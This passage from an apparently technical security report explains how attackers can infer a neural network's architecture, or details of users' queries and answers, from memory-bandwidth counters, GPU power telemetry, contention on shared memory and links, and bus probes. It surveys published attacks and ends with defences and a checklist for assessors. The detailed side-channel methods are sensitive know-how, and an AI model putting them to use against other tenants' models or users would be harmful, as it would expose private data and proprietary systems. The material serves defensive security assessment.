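These predictions come from arithmetic, and there is little evidence so far on how well they hold in protected systems. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, describes token generation as a predictable series of memory accesses that another tenant might be able to observe. It also notes a lack of systematic work on leaks through a transformer's attention patterns in trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas meant to keep out even the machine's operator.

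### How serving a model changes the trace

Providers rarely run a model in the simple way described above. Common optimisations change the trace, but most still leave some information that an observer can use.

Batching lets a provider generate the next token for several customers in one step, loading each weight once for all of them. On the chip assumed above, up to about 250 customers can share a step before the arithmetic for the weights takes longer than loading them. Below that number, the weight traffic per step looks the same for one customer as for a hundred, so batching does not hide the architecture.

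**The key-value cache.** Each block stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token so far, and rereads them at each step. In a standard block each list has *d* numbers, so at two bytes per number the block's cache grows by 16,384 bytes per token. After 1,000 tokens, reading the cache adds 8 microseconds to the block's time. After 24,576 tokens, reading it takes as long as loading the block's weights, so each repetition has doubled in length.

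An observer can tell from this growth how long the conversation is, and can also use it to work out *d*. A block's weights take up 12*d*<sup>2</sup>*b* bytes, and its cache grows by 2*db* bytes per token. Dividing the first by the second gives 6*d*, whatever the value of *b*. The method assumes that the observer is following a single conversation, that weights and cache use the same number of bytes per value, and that the model does not shrink its cache by sharing keys and values.

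**Quantisation.** Storing weights in fewer bits shortens the trace in proportion. At one byte per weight, the example block loads in 0.1 ms instead of 0.2 ms. An observer who does not know the precision cannot tell from the volume alone whether a 0.4 GB block has *d* = 4,096 at two bytes per weight or *d* ≈ 5,793 at one. However, 5,793 would be an unusual dimension for a design, and the nearest multiple of 128, 5,760, would make the block 1.1% smaller. Shrivastava and Sarangi warn that attackers can use what they know about the dimensions of published networks to rule out candidates in this way.

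**Fused kernels.** A kernel here is a small program that runs on the accelerator. By fusing several operations into one kernel, a compiler can keep intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. Moreau and colleagues list operator fusion among the steps TVM performs before generating code for VTA. If a compiler could fuse convolutions 6 and 7 of VGG-16 completely, the accelerator would still have to read their weights from memory, but it would avoid 0.8 MB of writes and the matching reads, which are a clue to the boundary between the two layers.

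When a model is split across eight chips, someone who observes one chip sees only part of the model. If the provider divides every matrix equally among the chips, each repetition shrinks to 0.025 ms, but there are still 32 per token. An observer unaware of the division would calculate *d* as about 1,450. If the provider gives each chip four whole blocks, the repetitions keep their full length, but there are only four per token. The chip then waits while the other seven process their blocks, unless it has other requests to process.

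### Traffic that depends on the input

In all of these examples, the content of the input does not affect the amount of traffic, although the length of a text does. In some other language models, the content also affects the traffic, so someone observing it may learn something about what a user wrote.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each block has several alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small routing layer selects a few of them for each token. Suppose the example block has eight experts and uses two per token. The attention matrices take up 134 MB and each expert 268 MB, so the chip loads 671 MB of the 2.3 GB it stores for the block. With a single user, this volume is the same for every token, and only an observer who sees addresses could tell which experts the chip has loaded. With two users, the chip loads between two and four experts, depending on how much the experts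 selected for each user overlap, so the block takes between 0.34 and 0.60 ms.

This variation is mostly noise to someone trying to recover the architecture, because identical blocks no longer take equally long. Averaging over many tokens would reduce the noise. The variation also comes in steps of 268 MB, which would reveal the size of an expert.

Sparse attention has a similar effect on the key-value cache. At each step, the model reads only the entries for the tokens that seem most relevant, instead of the whole cache, so its reads depend on the text. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *SPARLEAK*. Their spy program ran on the same GPU as the victim and used shared caches and address-translation hardware to infer which memory pages the victim was reading. Across three models, three sparse-attention methods and three datasets, the average success rate was 90.9% for inferring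 attributes of the user's query and 87.3% for reconstructing the response.

A plain bandwidth trace contains much less of this information. If the model always reads a tenth of its cache, the volume is the same whichever tenth it reads. But if it reads more entries for some texts than for others, the volume will vary too. An owner who uses sparse attention or a mixture of experts should therefore assess the risk to users' text, even if the architecture is public.

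## Observation through performance counters and telemetry

A bandwidth trace is easiest to get where the hardware already counts the bytes. In *SESAME*, Banerjee and colleagues note that modern chips commonly have precise memory-bandwidth counters, which help engineers diagnose slow programs. Cloud operators also collect telemetry, meaning routine readings such as power, temperature and memory use. How much these readings reveal about a model depends on what they measure, how often someone can read them, and who has permission.

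### Where a chip can count bytes

Banerjee and colleagues name three places for a byte counter: the interface to the last-level cache (the cache that a processor's cores share), the accelerator's DMA engine, and the DRAM controller.

Counters in the DMA engine, at the cache interface and in the DRAM controller can give different totals for the same layer. The DMA counter covers all of the accelerator's transfers and no other traffic. The cache-interface counter includes requests that the cache can answer itself, which never reach the DRAM controller. If a layer's weights are still in the cache from the last inference, the first two counters record a full load of the weights, while the DRAM counter records almost nothing. The DRAM counter may also combine the accelerator's traffic with the CPU's, unless the controller counts them separately.

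The chip's design determines which of these counters matter. Arm's Ethos NPUs, for example, can connect directly to the last-level cache, while other accelerators access system memory directly. A data-centre GPU usually keeps the weights in its own memory, so the host processor's counters record weight traffic only while the model is loading. After that, an observer needs the GPU's counters.

VTA had no suitable counter for the 2021 experiment, so Banerjee and colleagues added one to its DMA controller. The counter totaled the bytes of each read, and the driver fetched the total 250,000 times a second. They report that the traces looked similar when they connected the chip to the processor's cache instead of main memory, but they do not show those traces. The experiment demonstrates what a fast byte counter would reveal, but it does not establish that any commercial accelerator lets someone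 read its counters that fast.

### Who reads them, and why

In a cloud data centre, the hypervisor divides a machine among several customers' virtual machines and collects traffic figures for each customer. Operators use these figures to balance loads, control congestion and give each customer the promised share of the hardware. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a malicious hypervisor, which would already have the figures.

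Such an attacker needs a side channel only if the hypervisor cannot read the model directly. According to an article in ACM Queue, the hypervisor has full access to system and GPU memory on an NVIDIA H100 GPU without confidential computing. It could therefore copy the weights. An owner who distrusts the operator should turn on confidential computing, which runs the model in a trusted execution environment, before worrying about counters.

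A tenant who administers a virtual machine with a GPU to itself can only measure that machine's own work. The risk arises when several tenants or users share a GPU and one of them can read a figure for the whole device. This is most serious when an unprivileged process can read the figure, because anyone with an ordinary account could then measure other users' work.

### Sampling rate as the test of danger

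A byte counter reveals a layer or tile only if the observer can read it often enough. The calculation is simple:

samples per event = duration of the event ÷ interval between readings

The prototype's counter gave one reading every 4 microseconds (250 kHz). Loading 36,864 bytes of weights at 400 MB/s takes about 92 microseconds, which spans 23 readings. Loading a tile of 18,432 bytes spans 11 or 12 readings, enough to see when each burst starts and stops.

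Readings from commercial GPUs are usually much less frequent in the published attacks. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, read a GPU's power every 20 ms. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, managed seven readings a second. The table compares these intervals with the time the 32-block transformer from the previous section takes per token, about 6.8 ms.

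| Interval between readings | Readings while loading 36,864 bytes (92 µs) | Readings per transformer block (0.2 ms) | Readings per token (6.8 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 µs | 23 | 50 | 1,700 |
| 20 ms | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 143 ms | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

A 20 ms poll would cover about three tokens, so even if it returned bytes instead of power, it would show their total traffic but not the traffic of each layer.

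Two readings per block are also too few to find the brief dips between matrices. A 2-microsecond pause in loading halves the count in a 4-microsecond window that contains it, but lowers the count in a 100-microsecond window by only 2%. Ordinary variation could easily hide that drop.

A 20 ms poll can reveal more on a slower chip. The second convolution of VGG-16 needs at least 72 ms of arithmetic on the VTA prototype, so a byte counter read every 20 ms would give three or four readings for that layer. These readings would show the layer's average transfer rate but not its individual tiles. An assessor therefore has to compare the polling interval with the durations predicted for the actual model and chip.

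Repetition can partly make up for slow readings if a model performs the same inference repeatedly and the observer can read a running total of bytes. Readings that fall at different points in the cycle each show how much data the inference has moved by that point. Sorted by position in the cycle, they could form a much finer trace than a single inference provides. This would require very regular inferences and an accurate clock, and it would work less well if the driver had already averaged the readings.

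Fu and colleagues used repetition to learn about a user instead of an architecture. They ran a mixture-of-experts model whose private conversation history affected which experts it used for a later public request. Repeating the request many times turned tiny differences in running time into shifts that averaged 1.1 seconds in a validation run, long enough to detect by polling every 20 ms. The resulting age estimates for 60 synthetic authors were off by 7.8 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median.

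That experiment took 320 seconds of measurement per author and required the attacker to control the repeated requests. In a more realistic version, one unprivileged account sent the requests and read the power, and the average error rose to 9.6 years. Even in that version, the service let the account continue other people's sessions. The results are weak evidence of a practical attack on users, but they show that a measurement interval much longer than the time one token takes does not rule out every leak.

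### How NVIDIA restricted its counters

In November 2018, Naghibijouybari, Neupane, Qian and Abu-Ghazaleh of the University of California, Riverside, published *Rendered Insecure*, a paper on side-channel attacks through GPUs. bit-tech (2018) reported that these attacks could steal sensitive data such as passwords. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite the paper for an earlier attack on neural-network architectures, in which a spy program used interfaces that track the GPU's resources.

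*Leaky DNN* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extracted model architectures using counters read through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface, on a GPU that switched between programs. Chaudhuri and colleagues say this method is becoming less practical because newer GPUs often disable the counters or require administrator rights.

The US National Vulnerability Database's entry for the counter flaw, *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, describes a side channel that may give an attacker access to data processed on the GPU. The attacker needs local access. Naked Security reported a low severity score of 2.2 and wrote that the flaw also affected AMD and Intel GPUs. The low score is not very reassuring for a server with many users, since any of them may already have local access.

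NVIDIA responded by restricting the counters to administrators, starting with driver version 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, according to its support page. Naked Security reported at the time that users also had to change settings by hand. The restriction is now the default, according to *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (Kambli, 2026), a guide for customers of the cloud provider Crusoe.

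The same guide shows customers how to remove the restriction, which they may need to do to profile their programs. An assessor therefore has to check each machine, because someone may have removed the restriction and forgotten to restore it.

On Linux, there are now several ways to grant access. Since driver version R565, a process with the system's performance-monitoring privilege can read the counters without full administrator rights. Version R610 adds three separate permissions:

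| Permission | What the holder can measure |
|---|---|
| `profiler-context` | Activity within a single GPU context, the working environment of a program on the GPU |
| `profiler-device` | The same, plus activity across the whole device |
| `trace-device` | A hardware trace across the whole device |

The two device-wide permissions are more worrying on a shared GPU. An administrator cannot limit them to one GPU either, although they only let users profile GPUs they can already use. A developer who receives `profiler-device` to tune a program on a private GPU can therefore also use it on any shared GPU that the same account can access.

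If an older driver setting allows everyone to profile, all users have full access regardless of these newer permissions. If that setting restricts profiling to administrators, the newer permissions can still grant exceptions. The driver's status flag, `RmProfilingAdminOnly`, shows only the older setting, so a value of 1 does not prove that ordinary users have no access.

### Counters in confidential mode

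NVIDIA restricts counters further on GPUs that support confidential computing. It describes three modes for the H100. CC-Off is normal operation, CC-On disables all performance counters to prevent side-channel attacks, and CC-DevTools leaves them on for developers. The article in ACM Queue adds that the hardware enforces the block in CC mode. Hardware enforcement matters when the operator is the suspected attacker, because an operator who controls the host software could change a driver setting.

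Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, confirm the same policy for the newer Blackwell GPUs. They also discuss the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage a server. It normally gives access to GPU temperatures and performance counters, among other things. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks any path to tenant data and limits the remaining paths to "card health-only" detail. They do not list which readings this includes, so an assessor should check whether power and temperature are among them.

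CC-DevTools is unsafe for a confidential model. NVIDIA says the mode's security protections are disabled, while Nertney and Mandakolathur write that encryption remains active. Performance counters are available in this mode, according to both sources.

The owner can detect this mode through attestation, in which the hardware proves its identity and configuration. According to NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing on Hopper GPUs, a GPU in developer mode fails attestation. However, the driver automatically marks such a GPU as ready for work, whereas in CC-On the user or the attestation software must mark it ready. The owner should therefore run attestation before sending the model.

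Hopper servers also have a Protected PCIe mode, in which one virtual machine uses eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's release notes, profiling tools such as Nsight do not work in this mode. Lack of tool support is weaker assurance than a hardware block on the counters, so the owner should ask which applies.

These guarantees do not carry over to other manufacturers. *TEEcorrelate*, by Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues, reports that Intel's trusted execution environments restrict access to performance counters, while AMD's expose them to the host. The comparison concerns ordinary processors, but it is relevant to an NPU that shares the processor's cache or DRAM controller, because the processor's counters may include the NPU's traffic. For an Arm NPU or a cloud provider's own accelerator, the owner needs to ask about that particular chip and how the provider has configured it.

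### Power and temperature

Blocking access to the byte counters still leaves other telemetry available. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could recognise a transformer from the power draw and temperature of the GPU running it. They chose these readings because the values come from physical sensors and NVIDIA's standard tools report them to users without administrator rights.

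In the main experiments, each model ran on an NVIDIA A40 for 120 seconds per trace, with seven readings a second, or about 840 in total. There were 100 traces of each model, and each trace started with the GPU at 28°C. A small neural network was trained on 80% of the traces and tested on the rest.

| Models | What the classifier had to determine | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nine custom language transformers | Number of attention heads | 100% |
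| The four of these with 16 heads | Number of layers | 96.25% |
| Eight public language models | Which of four families | 89% on average, 95% at best |
| Four public T5 models | Number of attention heads | 100% |
| Two public Meta models | Number of layers | 100% |
| Eight public vision models | Which of four families | 84.75% on average, 91.25% at best |

Attention heads are the parallel parts into which a transformer divides its attention calculation. The classifier was trained on every model in the experiment, so it recovered the number of heads by identifying a known model rather than reconstructing an unknown one. For the two Meta models, finding the number of layers meant choosing between 12 and 24. The experiment does not show what would happen with a model outside the training set, such as one with 17 layers.

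Other work running on the GPU made little difference to accuracy. With a matrix multiplication running in parallel, average accuracy for the family of language models was 89.25%. Chaudhuri and colleagues report only a small drop with three or four concurrent processes.

Power is an imperfect proxy for memory traffic because it also depends on how much arithmetic the chip is doing and how hot it is, which is why the researchers let the GPU cool between traces. In a preliminary test on a laptop GPU, a transformer's power rose in visible steps, while a convolutional network's stayed at about 27.5 watts with no distinctive pattern across its layers. A bandwidth trace of such a network, by contrast, can vary strongly from layer to layer. The attack is therefore good evidence that slow telemetry can identify some models, but it does not demonstrate a leak through memory traffic.

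Chaudhuri and colleagues also used the architectural details they had extracted to create adversarial examples on substitutes for two vision transformers. The examples fooled the victim models in 83% to 99% of cases. These figures do not show how much the extracted details helped, because there is no comparison with substitutes of other architectures.

This access may exist even when each tenant has a separate part of the GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a GPU's computing units and memory among several users. Fu and colleagues gave a container one MIG part of an A100, and a process without administrator rights could still read the power draw of the whole GPU. They also describe an earlier attack, *Veiled Pathways*, in which a program in one MIG part read the throughput of the shared PCIe link and identified the language model running in another. Unlike power, PCIe throughput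 directly measures data transfer, but on the link to the CPU instead of the memory bus.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing. By their account, NVIDIA replied that operators should disable telemetry for more security-sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and MIG. Fu and colleagues repeat this advice. NVIDIA's documents support the advice for confidential computing, since they describe disabled counters and reduced management access in that mode. For MIG, the A100 test shows that operators cannot assume power readings are off by default.

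### Restricting counters as a defence

Restricting counters is easy and does not slow the model down, so it makes sense wherever nobody needs the counters. An administrator-only setting protects against ordinary users, while a hardware block also protects against the operator. Neither changes the memory traffic, so an observer may still be able to measure it in another way, such as through contention.

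Weissteiner and colleagues note that Intel's restriction limits operators' ability to balance load and detect anomalies for protected workloads. *TEEcorrelate* proposes a compromise that keeps the counters useful while reducing what they leak.

A simpler compromise is to report only total memory traffic over longer intervals, because balancing load between servers hardly requires a reading every 4 microseconds. If the operator is the suspected attacker, the hardware or protected firmware must enforce this limit. The totals would still help an attacker identify a model from a known list.

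Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest restricting power and temperature readings to administrators and leaving users with figures such as utilisation and memory use. But memory use can reveal a model's size. The example transformer's weights, including the output matrix, take up about 13.7 GB. An observer who knows that each weight uses two bytes could calculate that the model has about 6.9 billion weights, unless the server also reserves memory for other purposes. On a shared GPU, each tenant should see only its own memory use.

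### Checking a deployment

An assessor can work through the readings in this order:

1. List every counter and sensor that covers the accelerator. Include the cache interface, DMA engine, DRAM controller, external links, power, temperature and memory use, as well as the management controller.
2. Include monitoring software and its logs. An error message in the forum thread *NCU CLI fails to profile a kernel* warns that NVIDIA's monitoring tool DCGM may already be collecting profiling data. Someone who can read its logs may not need permission to read the counters.
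3. Try to read each value as an ordinary user, from a tenant's container, as the administrator of a virtual machine and from the host. Do this on the deployed configuration, because a status flag may miss exceptions.
4. Measure how often each value actually changes. Reading a sensor every microsecond is pointless if it updates every 20 ms. Try more than one tool, since a slow tool can make a sensor look slower than it is.
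5. Divide the predicted duration of a tile, a layer and a whole inference by that interval. A byte counter that gives several readings per tile or layer is a serious risk for a secret architecture. With less than one reading per inference, the main concern is identification.
6. On a confidential GPU, confirm through attestation that it is in full CC-On mode before loading the model. Repeat the checks after a driver update or a change of settings.

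## Observation through contention for shared memory

A program that cannot read counters may still be able to measure another program's memory traffic, because programs that share memory slow each other down. The attacker's program requests data from memory as fast as it can, in fixed-size batches, and times each batch. A batch that takes longer than usual suggests that another program was using the memory. Over a whole inference, the timings form a rough trace of the victim's memory bandwidth. The attacker needs no special privileges, only a program running on hardware that shares memory with the victim.

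### A simple model of the slowdown

Suppose the memory can deliver *C* bytes per second, the victim requests *v* and the attacker requests *a*. While *a* + *v* is less than *C*, both programs get everything they request, and the attacker measures *a* whatever the victim does. Once *a* + *v* exceeds *C*, the attacker gets only what the victim leaves:

observed bandwidth = *C* − *v*

The attacker can measure *C* while the victim is idle, then subtract to find *v*.

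The formula assumes that the victim always gets all the bandwidth it demands. If the memory controller instead gives two busy programs equal shares, the attacker's bandwidth never falls below *C*/2, so the attacker cannot distinguish between victim demands above *C*/2.

The table applies this to the VTA prototype's 400 MB/s memory, assuming a hypothetical second tenant and equal shares of the bandwidth. It uses the average weight-transfer rates calculated earlier for VGG-16 and ignores activation traffic.

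| Victim's layer | Victim's demand | Attacker requests 400 MB/s | Attacker requests 200 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (idle) | 0 MB/s | 400 MB/s | 200 MB/s |
| Convolution 9 | 33 MB/s | 367 MB/s | 200 MB/s |
| Convolution 11 | 131 MB/s | 269 MB/s | 200 MB/s |
| First fully connected | 400 MB/s | 200 MB/s | 200 MB/s |

An attacker who requests 400 MB/s can distinguish all four cases, but one who requests 200 MB/s learns nothing because the memory always meets that request in full. It has enough spare capacity during the convolutions, and an equal share is enough during the last layer. The 400 MB/s attacker also slows the victim down. The fully connected layer would take 514 ms to load instead of 257 ms, which the model's owner might notice.

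As with a DRAM counter, the attacker misses any traffic that the victim's cache absorbs. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect on a workstation, where a memory-intensive program on the CPU slowed a GPU's reads of main memory only when the program's data exceeded the CPU's 82.5 MB cache. The attacker's own cache also absorbs traffic, so the attacker must use batches too large to fit in it, which makes each measurement take longer.

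A third tenant with demand *w* changes the observed bandwidth to *C* − *v* − *w*, and the attacker cannot separate the two demands from a single measurement. Averaging over many inferences helps if the third tenant's traffic is independent of the victim's timing. The operating system may also interrupt the attacker's program in the middle of a batch, which looks like contention. Even without interruptions, the attacker's normal read time can drift. In Song and colleagues' measurements, it drifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds over a minute, while one real language model changed it by only about 6 nanoseconds.

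Banerjee and colleagues argue that a tenant on the same NPU could use contention to record a victim's traffic. They expect the attacker's bandwidth to drop in proportion to the size of the victim's load requests, because one DMA controller schedules both tenants' requests. They did not test this, since their experiment used only the added byte counter. An attacker timing its own requests may recover much less than the counter did.

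### A working attack on a system-on-chip

*Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks* (Cieslewicz, 2022), a master's thesis from the Colorado School of Mines, comes closest to testing the idea. Cieslewicz used an NVIDIA Xavier AGX, a system-on-chip whose CPU and GPU share one memory. The victim network ran on the GPU, and the attacker was an ordinary CPU program, like an app from an app store, with no access to the GPU or to performance counters.

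This program repeatedly copied one 13 MB array to another and timed each copy. Arrays smaller than about 8 MB had little effect on the memory controller, because most of the copying stayed in the CPU's caches. Running on two processor cores, the program generated about 49 GB/s of traffic.

Each copy took 0.7 ms on average, 175 times as long as the interval between counter readings in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment. The convolutions of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, took 3.5 ms on average, long enough for about five measurements. A pooling layer took only 0.29 ms, so a measurement rarely covered a pooling layer alone. Individual tiles would be even harder to see.

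The attack may have worked without saturating the memory. In a plot of how array size affects the memory controller, the utilisation axis ends at 40%. The simple model predicts no slowdown with this much bandwidth free, but real requests can delay one another in queues well before the memory reaches its maximum rate. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a memory with half its bandwidth unused is safe.

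Cieslewicz adapted a speech-recognition network to turn the traces into layers, since both tasks convert a waveform into a sequence of symbols. He generated 400 random networks from building blocks common in VGG and ResNet, and used 90% of them for training. The attack network received up to 150 traces of each victim network and produced a sequence of steps, each labelled as load, convolution, pooling or save.

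He measured the error rate as the number of steps to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the true sequence.

| Victim network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 random networks not used in training | 2.5% |
| VGG-19 | 8.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 10.0% |
| VGG-16 | 13.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 17.0% |

For VGG-16, this means three errors in a sequence of 22 steps. The thesis gives an average error rate of 5%, but the four well-known networks average 12%. The random networks are an easier test because the same generator produced the training data. Most errors were in the later layers, which run faster and leave fewer measurements.

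The attack reconstructed only part of the architecture, recovering the type and order of the layers but not their dimensions. It also missed the connections in the ResNets, because the GPU runs parallel branches one after another. Cieslewicz suggests that the bandwidth of each layer might reveal its dimensions, but he did not test this.

The experiment also made the attack easier. The victim's software signalled when an inference was running, and the operating system kept two cores free for the attacker, which an ordinary app could not normally arrange. Finding the start of an inference without that signal seems less of an obstacle, since the trace was flat when the system was idle and showed a repeating pattern when VGG-19 ran repeatedly. Most of the benefit of combining traces came from the first 25 or so. Adding 20% random noise to the traces raised the error rate to 10.8%, but random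 noise is a weak substitute for testing with other busy programs.

### Congestion on the links between chips

A program on the CPU may compete with a data-centre GPU for the links between the GPU and the rest of the machine, but not for the GPU's own memory.

Song and colleagues list two earlier attacks on PCIe. *LockedDown* times transfers on the PCIe bus, while *Invisible Probe* detects congestion at a PCIe switch and can work from one GPU against another. Such attacks could reveal more about an architecture when the server keeps some weights in main memory to save GPU memory, because those weights then cross PCIe during every inference. Song and colleagues measured about 58 GB/s of weight traffic on one server set up this way. An owner who offloads weights like this should protect PCIe traffic as carefully as traffic on a memory bus.

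*NVBleed*, the identification attack described earlier, concerns NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link between GPUs. The paper covers two generations of the link, and its attacks include two that spy on programs across several GPUs and one that works between virtual machines. NVLink carries data that GPUs send each other, such as the activations of a model split across them, but not the weights that each GPU reads from its own memory. Even a perfect NVLink trace would therefore differ from the bandwidth traces predicted for VGG-16.

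Faster links also make contention harder to create. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) point out that an earlier NVLink attack depends on saturating the link. They consider this increasingly difficult on links such as the 900 GB/s connection between CPU and GPU in NVIDIA's GH200.

### Delays with other causes

Several recent attacks also time the attacker's own program, but the delays they measure do not come from a shortage of bandwidth. A defence that smooths out the victim's weight traffic would therefore not necessarily stop these attacks.

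By default, two programs that share an NVIDIA GPU take turns running on it. The attacker therefore cannot compete directly with the victim's weight loads, but it can measure how long the victim's turns last. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, does this with a GPU program that runs an empty loop for slightly longer than one turn. The GPU interrupts the loop to run the victim, so the loop's total time includes one of the victim's turns.

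The attack ran on three generations of GPU without administrator rights or counters. It identified which of 20 image classifiers was being trained, with an average F1 score of 94.40%. The score fell to 85.87% when a fixed number of other programs were running, and to as low as 50.16% when that number varied. The experiment covered training, so it is only indirect evidence about inference.

**Page migration.** *PAGE404* targets the GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one module. When the GPU has read a region of the CPU's memory enough times (256 by default), the driver moves the relevant 64 KB page into the GPU's memory. The driver handles these moves for all tenants, and a move takes longer when the driver is busy launching another tenant's programs or allocating memory for them.

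The attacker repeatedly triggers moves of its own pages and counts how many reads it can make before each move finishes. On an idle system, the count is typically 20 to 30. In the experiments, the attacker and victim had separate MIG instances, and the attacker had only ordinary user rights. After 48 seconds of measurement, the attack identified with up to 94% accuracy which of 20 public language models was running. The largest had about 3 billion parameters.

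Nazaraliyev and colleagues then trained a classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, which used different driver versions. Accuracy fell to 72%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. The classifier used the burst of activity while the model was loading, so an attacker who arrives after that might do worse.

The signal reflects how the victim's software uses the driver, not how many bytes each layer loads. The 48-second traces also had only one sample every 0.4 ms, which is twice as long as the transformer in the earlier example takes to process a block. There is no reason to expect such a trace to reveal layer dimensions. NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the findings a security issue, partly because the leakage is coarse. That position is reasonable if the owner is trying to hide a new architecture, but not if the secret is which public model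 the owner started from.

**Address translation.** Song and colleagues put the attacker and victim on separate GPUs in the same server, with no NVLink between them. The attacker's GPU timed reads of its own buffer in main memory, which slowed down when the victim's GPU wrote to many different pages of main memory. With the write rate held at 4 GB/s, writes spread over a large region added about 80 nanoseconds to each read, while writes confined to a small region added no delay.

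Song and colleagues attribute this pattern to the IOMMU, the hardware that translates the memory addresses used by devices. A simple shortage of bandwidth would not produce the pattern. Writing to more pages makes the IOMMU look up more translations, which it reads from the same main memory. The delay disappeared when the researchers switched address translation off and returned when they switched it back on.

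The traffic that reveals an architecture barely affects this channel. Offloaded weights travel from main memory to the victim's GPU, and transfers in that direction changed the attacker's read time by at most 3 nanoseconds. Writes in the other direction, which carried activations and key-value data, revealed how long the victim spent generating and therefore roughly how long its answers were.

On five language models, the estimated and true answer lengths had rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.998, where 1 means a perfect ordering. These figures apply only to cases where the attacker could tell the requests apart. The full attack worked in six of nine runs on the three larger models. When one model was allowed to end its own answers, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. The attack failed completely against a production server running vLLM with LMCache, whose transfers came in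 short bursts.

The table separates the attacks by what they measure and recover.

| Attack | Attacker's position | Cause of the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cieslewicz | CPU program on the same chip | Memory bandwidth | Partial reconstruction: layer types and order |
| *NVBleed* | Program on a linked GPU | Link bandwidth | Identification |
| Kim and colleagues | Program on the same GPU | Scheduling | Identification |
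| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Another MIG instance | Page migration | Identification |
| Song and colleagues | Another GPU in the server | Address translation in shared memory | Answer length, not architecture |

Only Cieslewicz's attack recovers layers from contention for memory bandwidth, on a chip whose CPU and GPU share all their main memory. An unprivileged user of the same hardware could plausibly recover layer dimensions this way, but no one has demonstrated this.

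### What partitioning separates

MIG removes much of the sharing that a bandwidth attack needs. According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), each instance gets its own L2 cache banks, memory controllers, DRAM address buses, and ports on the network that connects them to the computing units. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes the same division on the H100. Contention for bandwidth to the GPU's memory should therefore disappear. In the simple model, each tenant has its own *C*, so the victim's demand no longer affects what the attacker observes.

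Other parts of the system remain shared. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG instances on the GH200 use the same 256 page-migration counters, in addition to the same driver. They also describe three attacks by other groups:

- Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed that instances share the last-level TLB, a cache of recent address translations.
- In *Behind Bars*, Gu and colleagues (2026) found some leakage between the separate cache partitions when a program uses memory barriers, instructions that make it wait for earlier memory operations to finish.
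- *MIGraine* exploits delays in handling page faults, which occur when a program needs a page that is not in the expected memory. It works even when each tenant has a separate virtual GPU.

MIG also does not partition the PCIe link, the power supply or the server's main memory. It therefore looks like a reasonable defence against reconstructing a model's layers from bandwidth, but not against identifying the model.

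Nazaraliyev and colleagues propose giving each instance its own migration counters and its own share of the driver's work. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software already gives each tenant a separate driver, but it does not support Arm-based machines such as the GH200. It might also move the delays to the software that manages the virtual GPUs, and the *MIGraine* result adds to that concern.

The operator can assign tenants on separate GPUs to different memory controllers. In a two-socket server, Song and colleagues measured a 336-nanosecond delay when attacker and victim used the same controller, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones. The operator has to confirm which GPU and memory belong to each socket, then keep the two tenants' buffers on separate controllers.

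A system-on-chip with one memory controller does not offer this option. Cieslewicz suggests giving the victim's requests priority, but under the simple model this could make the leak worse. The attacker would then get exactly *C* − *v*, even when the victim uses more than half the capacity. A fixed share for each program would be safer, provided that neither can use the other's unused share. If each program had 200 MB/s in the VGG-16 example, the attacker would measure 200 MB/s throughout. However, the first fully connected layer would always take 514 ms to load, even with no other program running.

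### When a dedicated machine is simpler

Partitioning requires the owner to know everything that the tenants share, including undocumented parts such as the GH200's migration counters. A machine without other tenants removes all of these channels at once. It is the simpler choice in three situations:

- The secret is which public model the owner uses, since identification needs only a coarse signal.
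- The server keeps weights or key-value data in main memory, where MIG does not separate the tenants.
- The provider cannot say which memory controller, PCIe switch and driver each tenant uses.

The owner should check that "dedicated" means the whole server and not just the GPU, because Song and colleagues' attack works between GPUs even when each has a single tenant. For a small model that needs a fraction of one GPU, a whole server may cost more than the secret is worth. MIG is then a sensible compromise if the owner mainly wants to protect layer dimensions.

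Renting the whole machine does not protect against the operator, who may still have access to counters, or against someone who can attach equipment to the machine. A phone that has to run other companies' apps can't be reserved this way, but its manufacturer can either keep those apps from running during a confidential inference or make sure that the inference does not affect their memory bandwidth.

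## Observation through bus probes and electromagnetic emissions

Someone with physical access to the hardware can attach a probe to the wires between the accelerator and its memory, or place a radio receiver nearby, without an account on the machine or permission to read its counters. A probe records more than a counter does because it also captures addresses. A receiver gives a rougher trace but works without touching the machine.

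### Reading an architecture from the addresses

Every transfer on a memory bus involves a command (read or write), an address and some data. If the chip encrypts only the data, someone with a probe cannot read the weights or the images but can still record the command, address and time of every transfer.

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018), in *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks Through Side-Channel Information Leaks*, used such a trace to work out the layers of a network. Their attacker chooses the input, so the size of the first image is known. The rest follows in five steps:

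1. Find the layer boundaries, where the chip first reads back freshly written results.
2. Measure the memory regions that hold the weights (which the chip only reads), the layer's input and its output. Counting the addresses in each region gives its size.
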